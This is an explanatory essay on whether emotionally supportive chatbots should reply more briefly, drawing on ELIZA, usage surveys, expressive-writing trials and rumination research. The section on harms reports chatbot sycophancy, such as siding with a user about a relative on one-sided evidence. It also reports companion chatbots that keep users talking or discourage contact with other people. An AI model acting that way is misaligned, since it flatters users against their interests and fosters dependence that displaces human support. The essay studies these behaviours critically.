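# Should Emotionally Supportive AI Sometimes Say Less?

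## What does it mean for a supportive AI to say less?

Emotionally supportive AI is AI that people turn to for comfort or for help thinking through a painful experience. Some of it comes as companion apps marketed for this purpose. Most people who confide in AI, though, use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which nobody designed as counsellors. These chatbots run on large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text to generate more), and they usually answer distress at length, with sympathy, an interpretation and advice. Saying less could mean several different things, and whether it would be better depends on which one is meant.

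Suppose someone types: "My sister hasn't spoken to me since Dad's funeral four months ago. I said something about the eulogy, she walked out, and now she won't pick up. I keep going over it. I don't even know if I did anything wrong."

A chatbot could answer "That sounds hard." This is a minimal response: a very short reply that shows attention and leaves the speaker free to go on. A reflection would hand back the substance of the message: "Four months on, you still can't tell whether you did something wrong." An open question would ask for more without suggesting an answer: "Which part do you keep going back to?" Or the chatbot could produce something closer to the usual style:

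"I'm so sorry. Losing your dad was painful enough, and having your sister pull away must feel like a second loss. Your feelings are completely valid. It sounds as if she is taking her grief out on you, because anger is often easier to carry than sadness. You could send her a short letter that asks for nothing back, perhaps just 'I miss you, and I'm here when you're ready.' Meanwhile, be gentle with yourself and spend time with people who knew your dad. Would you like me to help you draft the letter, or would you rather talk more about what happened at the funeral?"

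### Five kinds of less

"That sounds hard" is 3 words, and the long reply is 106. The long reply also gives more direction by explaining the sister's silence and proposing a next step. A non-directive reply would leave the topic, the interpretation and the next step to the person speaking.

It contains more validation too, which means telling someone that their feelings are understandable. Validation is easy to confuse with agreement. A chatbot that says "It makes sense that you're hurt" is validating the user's feelings, but if it adds "she is taking her grief out on you," it is taking a side in a quarrel it has heard about only from the user. A designer could remove the second sentence and keep the first.

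A system can also say less by doing less to keep the conversation going. The long reply ends with a sentence making two offers, which could be deleted without changing the rest. Finally, a system can take slower or fewer turns. It might wait before answering, suggest that the user write for fifteen minutes first, or end the conversation. This is visible only across a whole conversation, and short replies don't guarantee it, since a chatbot can send one-line replies for two hours.

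These properties often occur together, but they don't have to. "You did nothing wrong" is only four words long, but it settles the whole dispute in the user's favour, and "Go and see her tonight" is a five-word instruction. A long reply can be close to neutral: "You made a remark about the eulogy, your sister left, and for four months she hasn't picked up the phone. You've also said that you keep going over it and can't tell whether you did anything wrong. I can't tell either. I have only your side of it, I don't know what you said, and I don't know what she heard. You haven't said whether the two of you were close before, or whether anyone else in the family has talked to her, and I won't guess."

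| Reply | Words | Direction | Validation or agreement | Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds hard." | 3 | None | Slight validation | None |
| Reflection | 12 | Very little | None | None |
| Open question | 8 | Some: it narrows the topic | None | Asks for another turn |
| Usual long reply | 106 | Interpretation and advice | Both | Two offers |
| "You did nothing wrong." | 4 | Supplies the verdict | Full agreement | None |
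| "Go and see her tonight." | 5 | Dictates the next step | None | None |
| Neutral long reply | 87 | Very little | None | None |

An instruction to "be brief" is crude because it shortens the reply without determining which sentence remains. The AI may keep its verdict and cut everything else.

### ELIZA

The first chatbot, ELIZA, gave brief replies. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* dates it to 1964–66, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the program and named it after Eliza Doolittle.

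ELIZA had no model of what anyone meant. The program scanned the user's sentence for keywords and gave priority to the highest-ranking one (Weizenbaum, 1966). Each keyword had templates for cutting the sentence into pieces, with rules for putting the pieces back together around a stock phrase. Weizenbaum's illustration is a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and wants to seem interested. The foreigner can reply "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The rule turns any sentence of the form "I am X" into "How long have you been X". Another rule looks for "you" followed later by "me", drops whatever came before, and swaps the pronouns, so that "It seems that you hate me" becomes "What makes you think I hate you". When the program found no keyword, it either went back to something it had built from an earlier sentence or printed a content-free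 remark. An annotated copy of Weizenbaum's paper gives "I see" as an example of such a remark, which is a minimal response in the strict sense.

In the paper's sample conversation, the reply to a mention of the user's mother is "Tell me more about your family", and the message about the funeral would probably have received a similar reply.

The scripts imitated therapists who, following the psychologist Carl Rogers, reflect a client's words back and avoid steering the conversation. Weizenbaum chose this model because a psychiatric interview is one of the few conversations in which one party can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose. That assumption protects what Weizenbaum called the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood".

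Weizenbaum was troubled by how readily people confided in ELIZA, a program that understood nothing they told it. His secretary asked for some time with it and, after a few moments, asked him to leave the room. *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a lecture summary from the University of St Andrews, lists the reactions that shocked him: people wanted private conversations with ELIZA, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some people believed that the program had solved the problem of understanding language. Times Higher Education's *Deep Thought and delusions of grandeur* quotes his later statement that very short exposure could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

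Weizenbaum (1967) observed in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that a hard-to-interpret reply can raise the speaker's opinion of their conversation partner, because the speaker invents a clever reason for it. If the speaker has to invent too many such reasons, their whole image of the partner can collapse. Short, vague replies leave plenty of room for such inventions, which complicates the hope that quieter machines will be safer.

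ELIZA also held back only in some ways. It used few words and gave no advice, but twelve of its fifteen replies in the sample conversation asked the user for more. In taking initiative, it was closer to the long reply than to "That sounds hard." The evidence of how people responded to it is anecdotal, so it can't show how common attachment was, but it does show that people can confide in a program even when its replies are short and lack warmth. Researchers have since used ELIZA as a comparison in trials of newer chatbots.

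### How many people confide in chatbots

ELIZA's users were a few people with access to a typewriter terminal. Their successors are hard to count because the total depends on the definition. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied a narrow and a broad definition to the same 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. In 0.21% of them, a real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem, while 4.90%, or 23 times as many, touched on mental health at least peripherally.

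The share of people who use chatbots for emotional support is higher than the share of conversations about it, because someone who confides in a chatbot twice a year may also ask it for recipes every day. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites around 25% of people and roughly 3% of conversations. Anthropic, which makes Claude, classed 2.9% of Claude conversations in 2025 as "affective", a category that includes coaching, counselling and companionship. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported about 6%, but its category also includes careers and money, so the two figures don't show growth.

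Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of U.S. adults surveyed in February 2026 use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five use them for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), based on a May survey by Elon University, counts 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", a category that includes people who use chatbots only for amusement. Only 32% of that group had used one to discuss their feelings or what was on their minds. They make up about 9% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's 10% of adults.

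British estimates vary more widely. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that 33% of 2,028 UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. These adults had joined a month-long study of talking to an AI, which may have attracted people who already liked the idea. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) describes an Oxford survey of 24,132 students in England in early 2025, in which 2.7% had used a general-purpose chatbot for "mental health support" in the past year. A teenager who complains to ChatGPT about a friend may not consider that mental health support. In the United States, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* reports that 19.2% of adolescents and young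 adults have ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice.

Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, reviewed published figures ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users and estimated 27%. They are rightly cautious about that estimate because surveys that verified who was answering averaged 19%, while the others averaged 35.8%. The safest estimate is probably that one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support and would describe it that way. Looser definitions raise that to a quarter or a third.

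### Three harms and a hypothesis

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or side with the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Anthropic gives the example of a model agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing one side of the story. The long reply about the funeral is similar, though gentler, because nothing in the message supports its theory about the sister. Anthropic's automatic classifier detected sycophancy in 25% of conversations seeking guidance about relationships, compared with 9% of all conversations seeking guidance. Only conversations about spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 35% of companion users said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much.

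Dependence is reliance on an AI that is hard to give up, or that displaces a person's own coping or human support. Heavy use alone doesn't meet this definition. Kirk and colleagues look for a split between "liking" and "wanting", in which people keep seeking the conversations while enjoying them less. The figures on displacement are partly reassuring. Dolan reports that 92.1% of students in the Oxford survey who used chatbots for support had also found help elsewhere. But 27% of companion users in the Elon survey said that their chatbot sometimes wants to keep them talking, and 6% said that it discourages them from talking with other people.

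The user who writes "I keep going over it" may already be ruminating, which means dwelling repeatedly and passively on distress and its causes without moving towards a resolution. In co-rumination, two parties do this together, returning to the same problem and feelings. An offer to "talk more about what happened at the funeral" could lead to more rumination or help the user finally make sense of the quarrel, and one message isn't enough to tell which.

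People value the same behaviours in supportive AI that they worry about. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed discussions on Reddit and traced the support users described to validation, reflective prompting and companionship. In the same discussions, users also expressed fears of dependency and of validation shading into delusion.

The case for saying less is therefore a hypothesis. Much of the relief in confiding may come from putting distress into words, which people do whether or not anyone replies. If so, a chatbot can say less without losing much of the benefit, and particular cuts should reduce particular harms. If it gives no opinion of the sister, it can't flatter the user by agreeing about her. If it ends a reply without offering to do more, the user has less reason to stay. Leaving the next step open gives the user practice in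 finding it, and a slower exchange might interrupt repetitive thinking. The hypothesis fails if the reply is what helps, if silence leaves some people alone with the same repeating thoughts, or if people grow attached to almost anything that answers, as some of ELIZA's users seem to have done. The first assumption, at least, has long-standing support from experiments in which people wrote about the worst things that had happened to them and received no reply.

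## Does writing about distress help when nobody answers?

In November 1983, 46 psychology students sat alone in cubicles and wrote for 15 minutes on each of four consecutive evenings. Pennebaker and Beall, who reported the experiment in *Confronting a Traumatic Event* (1986), chose writing over conversation because they wanted to know how disclosure affects people when nobody responds. The experiment became the model for many later studies.

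The researchers assigned the students to groups at random. Twelve were controls, who described something trivial each evening, such as their living room or the shoes they were wearing. The other 34 wrote about their own traumatic experiences. Of these, twelve described only their feelings, eleven only the facts, and eleven both. Before and after each session, an experimenter who didn't know the student's group took the student's blood pressure and handed over a mood questionnaire. The student then dropped the essay, marked with a number instead of a name, in a box by the door, and nobody commented on it.

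More than a quarter of the trauma essays dealt with a death. One woman wrote that she had taught her brother to sail and that he drowned on his first solo outing. Students who wrote about their feelings, with or without the facts of the trauma, were in a worse mood after writing than before, while the controls felt slightly better.

Any benefit came later. The student health centre supplied the number of visits each student made for illness from late August up to the experiment and for six months after it. The average rose from 0.33 visits to 1.33 for the controls, from 0.33 to 1.58 for the feelings-only group, and from 0.27 to about 1.45 for the facts-only group. Students who had written about both feelings and facts stayed at 0.54, even though the second period was more than twice as long.

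This result is fragile. It rests on roughly 6 visits by 11 students against 16 visits by 12 controls, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055, against a cutoff of 0.05). Pennebaker and Beall had also told the students, straight after the last session, that writing might improve their health, and some of them kept writing on their own. The two psychologists called their findings "promising rather than definitive".

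This experiment led to expressive writing, in which people write privately about their thoughts and feelings on a hard experience, usually for 15 to 20 minutes on several days. *Writing About Emotional Experiences as a Therapeutic Process* (Pennebaker, 1997) gives the standard instruction, which asks people to "really let go and explore your very deepest emotions and thoughts". They may keep to one topic or change it daily, they needn't worry about spelling, and the only rule is to keep writing until the time is up. Even an eventual reader may be unnecessary. Pennebaker describes a master's thesis in which some students wrote on a toy pad that erased their words when they lifted the cover. Their bodily arousal and self-reports didn't differ from those of students who handed in their pages.

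### How large is the benefit?

Gao (2022), in *Research on Expressive Writing in Psychology*, counted 1,429 papers on the subject by the end of 2021. Researchers use meta-analysis to pool the results of separate studies into one estimate. They usually report it as an effect size (d or g), the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations.

An early meta-analysis, *Written Emotional Expression* (Smyth, 1998), combined 13 randomised experiments on 806 healthy people and found an average benefit of d = 0.47 a month or more after the writing. Removing the study with the largest effect lowered this to 0.41. The benefit was largest for physiological measures such as immune response (0.68) and for psychological well-being (0.66). It was smaller for reported health (0.42) and for general functioning, which included grades and finding a job (0.33). Habits such as exercise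 and drinking didn't change. Straight after writing, people were considerably more distressed than controls (d = 0.84).

Later estimates were lower. Frisina, Borod and Lepore (2004) pooled nine studies of people with physical or psychiatric illnesses. According to *Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms* (Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling, 2018), the benefit was small for physical health (d = 0.21) and not statistically significant for psychological health. In *Experimental disclosure and its moderators*, Frattaroli (2006) pooled 146 randomised studies and found an average effect of r = 0.075.

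That figure is a correlation, which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. For groups of equal size it converts to d as follows:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.15 / √(1 − 0.0056) ≈ 0.15

A more intuitive measure is the chance that a randomly chosen writer does better than a randomly chosen control. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, that chance is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The chance is 54% for Frattaroli's average of d = 0.15 and 63% for Smyth's 0.47, compared with 50% for an exercise with no effect.

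Two later meta-analyses focused on mood. Reinhold and colleagues looked only at depressive symptoms in physically healthy adults, and excluded studies that had recruited people because of trauma or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Across 39 trials, they found a very small benefit straight after the last session (g = 0.09) and almost none at the first follow-up, on average six months later (g = 0.03). Guo (2023) pooled 31 trials with later follow-ups, covering depression, anxiety and stress in people who were healthy or had symptoms too mild for a diagnosis. According to Simply Psychology's *Expressive Writing for Anxiety, Depression, & Stress*, Guo found an average benefit of g = 0.12, which appeared at follow-up but not straight after writing.

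| Meta-analysis | Trials | Outcome | Average benefit | Chance that a writer does better than a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth | 13 | Health, well-being and functioning | 0.47 | 63% |
| Frattaroli | 146 | Physical and psychological outcomes of many kinds | 0.15 | 54% |
| Reinhold and colleagues | 39 | Depression at first follow-up | 0.03 (not significant) | 51% |
| Guo | 31 | Depression, anxiety and stress | 0.12 | 53% |

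### Why the reviews disagree

Rude, Lantrip and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects*, count three meta-analyses that found a benefit and three that didn't. Some of the disagreement comes from statistical methods. Frattaroli criticised Smyth and Frisina for using fixed-effects analysis, which treats all the studies as estimates of one true effect and so supports conclusions only about those studies. Frattaroli used random effects, which allow the true effect to vary between studies and so suit research whose participants range from first-year students to prisoners. But the drop in effect size from 0.47 to 0.15 probably has less to do with the change of method than with the addition of more than a hundred studies, many of them dissertations. The earlier estimate came from 13 small experiments and could easily have been too high.

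The reviews also measured different outcomes. Most found stronger effects on physical health than on psychological health, so a review that includes immune tests and doctor's visits will tend to report a larger benefit than one limited to depression. Someone who writes to a chatbot about a sister's silence is presumably hoping to feel better, so the smaller psychological effects are more relevant.

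The Guo and Reinhold reviews are harder to reconcile. Each covered about 4,000 people, but Guo found a benefit that appeared late, while Reinhold found a slight benefit that vanished. Reinhold and colleagues warn that only 22 of their comparisons measured depression straight after writing, so the apparent fading may come from comparing different sets of studies. Their follow-up estimate was also imprecise, ranging from a benefit of 0.16 to a harm of 0.09, which includes Guo's figure of 0.12. When they dropped one study with an implausibly large effect, however, the range narrowed to between a benefit of 0.03 and a harm of 0.06, which excludes Guo's figure. For depression alone, in people without PTSD or physical illness, the average long-term benefit of a few sessions is probably close to zero. Guo's figure may be higher partly because of effects on anxiety and stress.

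More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals*, a 2026 review of trials with doctors, nurses and other health workers, found that depressive and post-traumatic symptoms improved most consistently, while anxiety responded less. In *Evaluation of expressive writing for postpartum health*, a trial with new mothers, expressive writing did no better than neutral writing or ordinary care for physical quality of life at one and six months.

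The reviews also disagree about who benefits and on what schedule. Smyth found larger effects in studies with more men, while Reinhold and colleagues found larger effects in studies with more women. Smyth found that spreading the sessions over a longer period helped, but Guo found that gaps of one to three days worked best. An average effect this small is also consistent with writing helping some people and making others worse.

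I would still not dismiss the method.

Three or four writing sessions take about an hour in total and are free, so even a benefit this small can be worth having. But it is much too small to show that most of the relief in confiding comes from putting distress into words.

### Writing, talking and thinking

Most of these trials compare writing about trauma with writing about something dull. But someone who keeps going over a quarrel and doesn't write about it will probably keep thinking about it. Lyubomirsky, Sousa and Dickerhoof (2006), as described in Valtonen's *The Health Benefits of Autobiographical Writing* (2020), compared writing with thinking. Twenty students wrote about their worst experience for 15 minutes on three days, twenty spent the same time thinking about theirs, and 36 did neither. Four weeks later, the writers reported greater life satisfaction, better mental health and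 social functioning, and fewer physical symptoms than the thinkers. A group that talked into a tape recorder also did better than the thinkers.

The experiment was small, with twenty students in each group. The students who only thought about a bad experience ended up less satisfied than those who did nothing, so part of the writers' advantage over them reflects the harm of brooding. The experiment is better evidence that writing about a bad experience beats dwelling on it in silence than that writing beats leaving it alone.

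Talking seems to work about as well as writing. Pennebaker reports that most studies comparing the two found similar effects on mood and biological measures, whether people talked into a tape recorder or to a therapist. Expression without words helped less in an experiment by Krantz and Pennebaker. Students who expressed a trauma through bodily movement said they felt happier in the following months, but only those who moved and then wrote had better physical health and higher grades.

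### What would an interruption do?

Valtonen quotes the psychologist Laura King as saying that expressive writing has health benefits and that "no one really knows why". The main explanations lead to different predictions about a chatbot that replies before the person has finished writing.

Pennebaker originally theorized that inhibition, the continual effort of keeping a painful experience to oneself, strains the body, and that disclosure ends the strain. If that is right, a reply does no harm as long as the person keeps disclosing, but anything that makes them guarded is a risk. In *The Psychophysiology of Confession* (Pennebaker, Hughes and O'Heeron, 1987), people talked about a trauma either alone with a tape recorder or to a "confessor" behind a curtain, and the confessor's presence inhibited their talking even though the confessor stayed silent. A chatbot might inhibit people less than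 a person does, as the readiness of ELIZA's users to confide in it suggests. However, Greenberg and Stone found that people gained as much from writing about traumas they had already disclosed as from writing about ones they had kept secret, which is a problem for the theory.

Another possibility is that writing works like exposure therapy, in which a patient faces a feared memory repeatedly until the reaction to it weakens. If so, a comforting reply or a change of subject could end the exposure too soon, while a question that led back to the memory would prolong it. In the 1986 experiment, students who wrote about both facts and feelings had a large rise in blood pressure after the first essay and moderate falls after the later ones, as this theory would predict. But Smyth found that studies in which writing caused more immediate distress didn't report greater benefits later. Smyth suggests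 that some distress may be necessary but that more doesn't help.

Pennebaker later favoured the idea that writers benefit by turning a disordered experience into a coherent story. In a computer analysis of essays from six studies, people whose health improved had used more causal words ("because", "reason") and insight words ("understand", "realize") as the days went on. Their essays were poorly organised at first but told a story by the end. This is only a correlation, and people who were recovering anyway may have written more coherently. Smyth and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in 2001 in which some people wrote about a trauma as a narrative and others wrote about it in fragments. The results suggested that a narrative may be necessary for the benefit.

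Turning an experience into a finished story might also stop people from returning to parts of it in their thoughts. *Leisure Activities*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Klein and Boals in which students wrote about a negative, positive or neutral experience. Those who wrote about a negative one had fewer intrusive thoughts afterwards than the others, and larger gains in working memory (the capacity to hold and use information over a few seconds).

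On this account, both the timing and the content of a reply matter. Replying after the user has written only two sentences could interrupt their train of thought. A reply such as "She is taking her grief out on you" would give them an explanation before they had worked out their own, and it might be wrong. Asking "What happened just before she walked out?" could help them put the events in order.

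Writing may also help people gain distance from themselves and look at an experience on the page as an observer would. Rude and colleagues cite experiments by Kross and Ayduk in which people who analysed bad experiences from a distance fared better than those who relived them. A reply could help by offering an outside view, or hinder by drawing the person back into the experience with sympathy. There is still little evidence that writing instructions can create this distance. In *Effects of Reappraisal and Self-Compassion Expressive Writing on Emotion Regulation* (Jacques and Alves, 2025), 66 students wrote about an experience, either reappraising it (seeing it differently to change how they felt about it) or showing compassion for themselves. Heart rate fell in both groups, as did difficulty in identifying and describing feelings, but everyone did one of the two exercises, so the study can't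 show how much either contributed.

Several of these processes may operate together. Exposure and story-building give the clearest reasons for a chatbot to wait while the user is still writing, but neither theory is a reason to withhold a reply afterwards.

### Encouragement before the writing starts

Rude and colleagues tested whether a supportive message beforehand would make expressive writing more effective. They randomly assigned students to one of three online exercises, done for 15 minutes on each of three days, and 833 students completed the study. One group received the traditional instructions. Another received the same instructions after a message of about 165 words. The message explained that shame, rage and sadness are common after difficult events, encouraged students to be curious about such feelings instead of pushing them away, and suggested treating themselves as they would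 a close friend. The control group described how they spent their time.

Two weeks later, depression scores in the three groups didn't differ significantly. The average was 21.36 after traditional writing, 20.68 after writing with the acceptance message and 20.80 in the control group. A difference appeared only among the 29% of students who wrote more than about 1,725 words over the three sessions. In this subset, those who had read the acceptance message were less depressed than those in either of the other groups. Traditional writing did no better than the control exercise at any length.

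Rude and colleagues treat essay length as a rough sign of engagement, and they found some support for this. Students who wrote more said they had followed the instructions more closely and were in a lower mood immediately afterwards. But the researchers didn't assign essay length, so students who wrote more may have differed in other ways, such as fluency. The result needs to be tested in a trial that deliberately increases engagement.

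Still, it complicates the case for brevity. The acceptance message is longer than the 106-word reply about the funeral, and much of it is validation. But it came before the writing and did not comment on anyone's particular story. A chatbot could likewise say something encouraging, suggest fifteen minutes of writing, and then leave the person to write. This would involve fewer turns and less interpretation, though not necessarily fewer words.

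### Keeping a journal

People can confide in chatbots for months, so reflective journaling is a closer comparison than three timed writing sessions. It means writing regularly about one's experiences to understand them, with or without prompts. There is less evidence for it than for expressive writing, and researchers have only recently begun to compare it with chatbots.

Valtonen cites a survey by Robinson of 34 regular writers, 84% of whom said writing had therapeutic value for them. People who found writing useless would probably have stopped, so the survey can't show what would happen if a chatbot recommended journaling to everyone.

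There are more trials of exercises that direct attention to something good. *Positive expressive writing interventions, subjective health and wellbeing in non-clinical populations* (Hoult, Wetherell and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 51 studies of techniques such as writing about gratitude or one's best possible future self. The benefits were fairly consistent for happiness and optimism but less so for stress and anxiety. The reviewers rated every study's quality as poor or fair. Writing a gratitude list is also a different task from writing about a family quarrel, so these results support journaling about distress only indirectly.

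We can't tell from the expressive writing trials what a hundred evenings of journaling would do. Reinhold and colleagues found that the benefit grew by about 0.03 with each additional session, but their studies averaged fewer than four sessions. Guo found no difference by number of sessions.

### From an empty page to a quiet chatbot

The larger difficulty is that expressive writing trials typically compare writing about distress with neutral writing or no writing, which doesn't test whether a reply adds anything. To test that, researchers would have to ask two groups to write the same kind of thing and reply to only one.

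Some findings come closer to that test, but they conflict. The studies in which talking to a therapist had similar effects to writing suggest that a listener's replies may add little. But Reinhold and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis by van Emmerik, Reijntjes and Kamphuis that found an average benefit of g = 0.81, far above anything in the table. It covered nine studies in which trained therapists conducted writing treatment for people with PTSD. These patients were more severely distressed than most volunteers in writing trials, and the therapists did more than reply, so the larger benefit can't be attributed to feedback alone.

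Participants in a writing trial also know that nobody will answer, whereas someone who messages a chatbot expects a response and may take silence as a rebuff. Chatbot users write much less, too. Students given the traditional instructions by Rude and colleagues produced about 500 words per session, while the message about the funeral is 41 words long. The reply "That sounds hard" leaves the user room to write more, but it isn't a request to do so, unlike the instructions in a writing trial.

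## When does putting distress into words make it worse?

If expressive writing harms anyone, it is most likely to harm people who ruminate. They already spend a lot of time thinking about their distress, and following the standard writing instructions means spending more.

Much of what psychologists know about rumination comes from Susan Nolen-Hoeksema. *Thinking About Rumination* (Lyubomirsky, Layous et al., 2015) recounts that she began by asking why women become depressed about twice as often as men. She found little support for the usual explanations, from hormones to psychoanalytic theory. She proposed that women more often respond to a low mood by dwelling on it, its causes and its implications, which makes it worse, while men more often distract themselves, which relieves it.

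Rumination can sustain itself by bringing back negative memories. In *Effects of Ruminative and Distracting Responses to Depressed Mood* (Lyubomirsky, Caldwell and Nolen-Hoeksema, 1998), students in a low mood were asked either to ruminate or to distract themselves, and then to recall memories from their own lives. Those who had ruminated recalled more negative ones. Someone brooding over a sister's silence is therefore likely to remember other times when she was cold, and the silence starts to look like part of a pattern. *Rethinking Rumination* (Nolen-Hoeksema, Wisco and Lyubomirsky, 2008) adds that rumination impairs problem solving, hinders practical action and erodes support from other people. The original problem therefore remains, and the person has more to ruminate about.

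In the laboratory, rumination worsens mood only in people who were already low. Outside the laboratory, as Nolen-Hoeksema and colleagues acknowledge, rumination predicts who will become depressed more consistently than it predicts how long a depression will last. Dozens of experiments show that pleasant distractions relieve a low mood, but people who say they often use them aren't consistently less depressed.

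### Brooding and reflection

Researchers usually measure rumination with a 22-item questionnaire about what people do when they feel down. Some items, such as "think about how sad you feel", closely resemble symptoms of depression, so scores were bound to correlate with depression. In *Rumination Reconsidered*, Treynor, Gonzalez and Nolen-Hoeksema (2003) removed twelve such items and found that the other ten fell into two groups of five.

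One group of items, called brooding, includes thinking "What am I doing to deserve this?" and thinking about a recent situation, wishing it had gone better. The other group, called reflection, includes going off alone to think about one's feelings and analysing recent events to understand them. Another reflection item, "Write down what you are thinking and analyze it", is close to a definition of reflective journaling.

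Treynor and colleagues analyzed interviews with 1,130 Californian adults, who were each questioned twice, a year apart. Brooding correlated with depression at the first interview (r = 0.44) and with depression a year later (0.37). For reflection, the correlations were only 0.12 and 0.08. In a model that adjusted for initial depression, brooding predicted slightly more depression a year later (coefficient 0.16) and reflection very slightly less (−0.06).

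Psychologists often cite this as evidence that reflection is the healthy kind of rumination, but the evidence for its benefits is weak, much weaker than the evidence that brooding is harmful. On its own, reflection was associated with slightly more depression a year later. It was associated with less depression only after controlling for brooding and earlier depression. People who reflect more also tend to brood more (r = 0.37).

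Brooding was more common among people who felt they had little control over important events in their lives, while reflection had no significant link with this feeling. This is a concern with the message about the funeral, because the user can't make the sister pick up the phone.

### Writing after a separation

Psychologist David Sbarra expected writing to be most useful to people who were brooding over a failed marriage or trying to make sense of it. He and his colleagues tested this in *Expressive Writing Can Impede Emotional Recovery Following Marital Separation* (2013) with 90 adults who had separated from a spouse about three months earlier on average.

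The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three exercises, done for 20 minutes a day over three days. One group did traditional expressive writing. Another told the story of their marriage and its collapse, with a beginning, a middle and an imagined end in the future. The control group wrote about details of their day, such as when the alarm woke them and what they had for breakfast, and left out emotions and opinions.

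The result was the opposite of the prediction. Eight months later, the people prone to brooding were least distressed if they had done the control exercise, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Post-Divorce Journaling May Hinder Healing for Some*. People who were actively searching for meaning also did worse after expressive writing, whether or not they wrote it as a story. For people who weren't brooding, the choice of exercise made little difference. In Sbarra's view, someone who already goes over an event again and again will feel worse if a psychologist tells them to go over it once more.

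However, the experiment had no group that wrote nothing, so expressive writing may have slowed the brooders' recovery, or writing about breakfast may have sped it up. Sbarra takes the second possibility seriously. The Association for Psychological Science's *It was a dark and stormy divorce* suggests that thinking about lunch and laundry distracted people from their brooding and drew them back into daily life. If expressive writing did harm, a chatbot should avoid inviting a ruminating user to say more about their feelings. If writing about breakfast helped, the chatbot should also steer the user towards something ordinary.

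### Writing among people who hide their feelings

Gortner, Rude and Pennebaker reported in *Benefits of Expressive Writing in Lowering Rumination and Depressive Symptoms* (2006) that writing could reduce brooding. They recruited students who had been depressed in the past but currently had few symptoms. For 20 minutes on each of three consecutive days, the students either did expressive writing or described how they used their time. The researchers analyzed data from 90 students, whom they divided at the midpoint of an emotional suppression scale with items such as "I keep my emotions to myself."

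| Students | Exercise | Number | Depression before | Depression at 6 months | Brooding before | Brooding at 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High suppression | Expressive | 24 | 6.58 | 4.46 | 4.04 | 2.96 |
| High suppression | Control | 24 | 5.13 | 6.25 | 2.83 | 3.38 |
| Low suppression | Expressive | 28 | 5.63 | 7.00 | 3.57 | 4.00 |
| Low suppression | Control | 14 | 4.57 | 4.21 | 3.14 | 2.86 |

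Among students who usually hid their emotions, those who did expressive writing were less depressed at six months than the controls, after adjustment for starting scores (p = 0.03). They also brooded less (p = 0.04), but their reflection scores showed no effect. Among students who expressed emotions more freely, the expressive writers were on average more depressed than the controls, though this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Expressive writing had no significant effect on the students as a whole, or on either group at five weeks.

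The students' comments fit the numbers. One student who rarely showed emotion wrote that having to put feelings on paper had "literally changed me". A more open student said she always talked to her friends, so the writing hadn't affected her much.

Gortner and colleagues found that writing no longer had a significant effect on depression once they accounted for the change in brooding, and they conclude that writing relieved depression by reducing brooding. But they measured both at the same visit, so the students may have brooded less because they were less depressed. The differences are also small, and every average in the table is far below 13 or 14, where clinicians often place the threshold for mild depression on this scale.

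### What separates the helpful cases from the harmful ones?

A tendency to brood isn't enough to make expressive writing harmful. In *Expressive writing buffers against maladaptive rumination*, Sloan, Marx and colleagues (2008) assessed 69 students at the beginning of their first semester at college and followed them for six months. According to the study's abstract, which the blog post *How to quickly and easily fight depression* reproduces, at two, four and six months students who brooded more had fewer depressive symptoms after expressive writing than students who brooded less. So we can't assume that writing helps people who bottle up their feelings and harms people who brood, even though these were largely separate traits in Gortner's sample, with a correlation of only 0.09.

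Timing may be part of the explanation. Sbarra's participants were going through a separation, and his team suspects that writing about an experience that is still raw can intensify the distress. Gortner's students were not depressed at the time and could choose their own topics, including events long past. The user whose sister stopped speaking to them four months ago is more like Sbarra's participants, because the quarrel is still going on.

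What people write also seems to matter. In *Journaling about stressful events* (2002), Ullrich and Lutgendorf randomly assigned 122 students to keep a journal for a month about their emotions concerning a stressful or traumatic event, both their emotions and their thoughts about such an event, or events in the news. The students who wrote about both emotions and thoughts became more aware of benefits from the event. Those who wrote about emotions alone reported more severe symptoms of illness than either other group, apparently because they focused more on negative feelings.

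These outcomes are illness and perceived benefits, so the study doesn't show that emotional writing increased rumination. One strength of the study is that participants wrote for a month, much longer than in most expressive writing trials.

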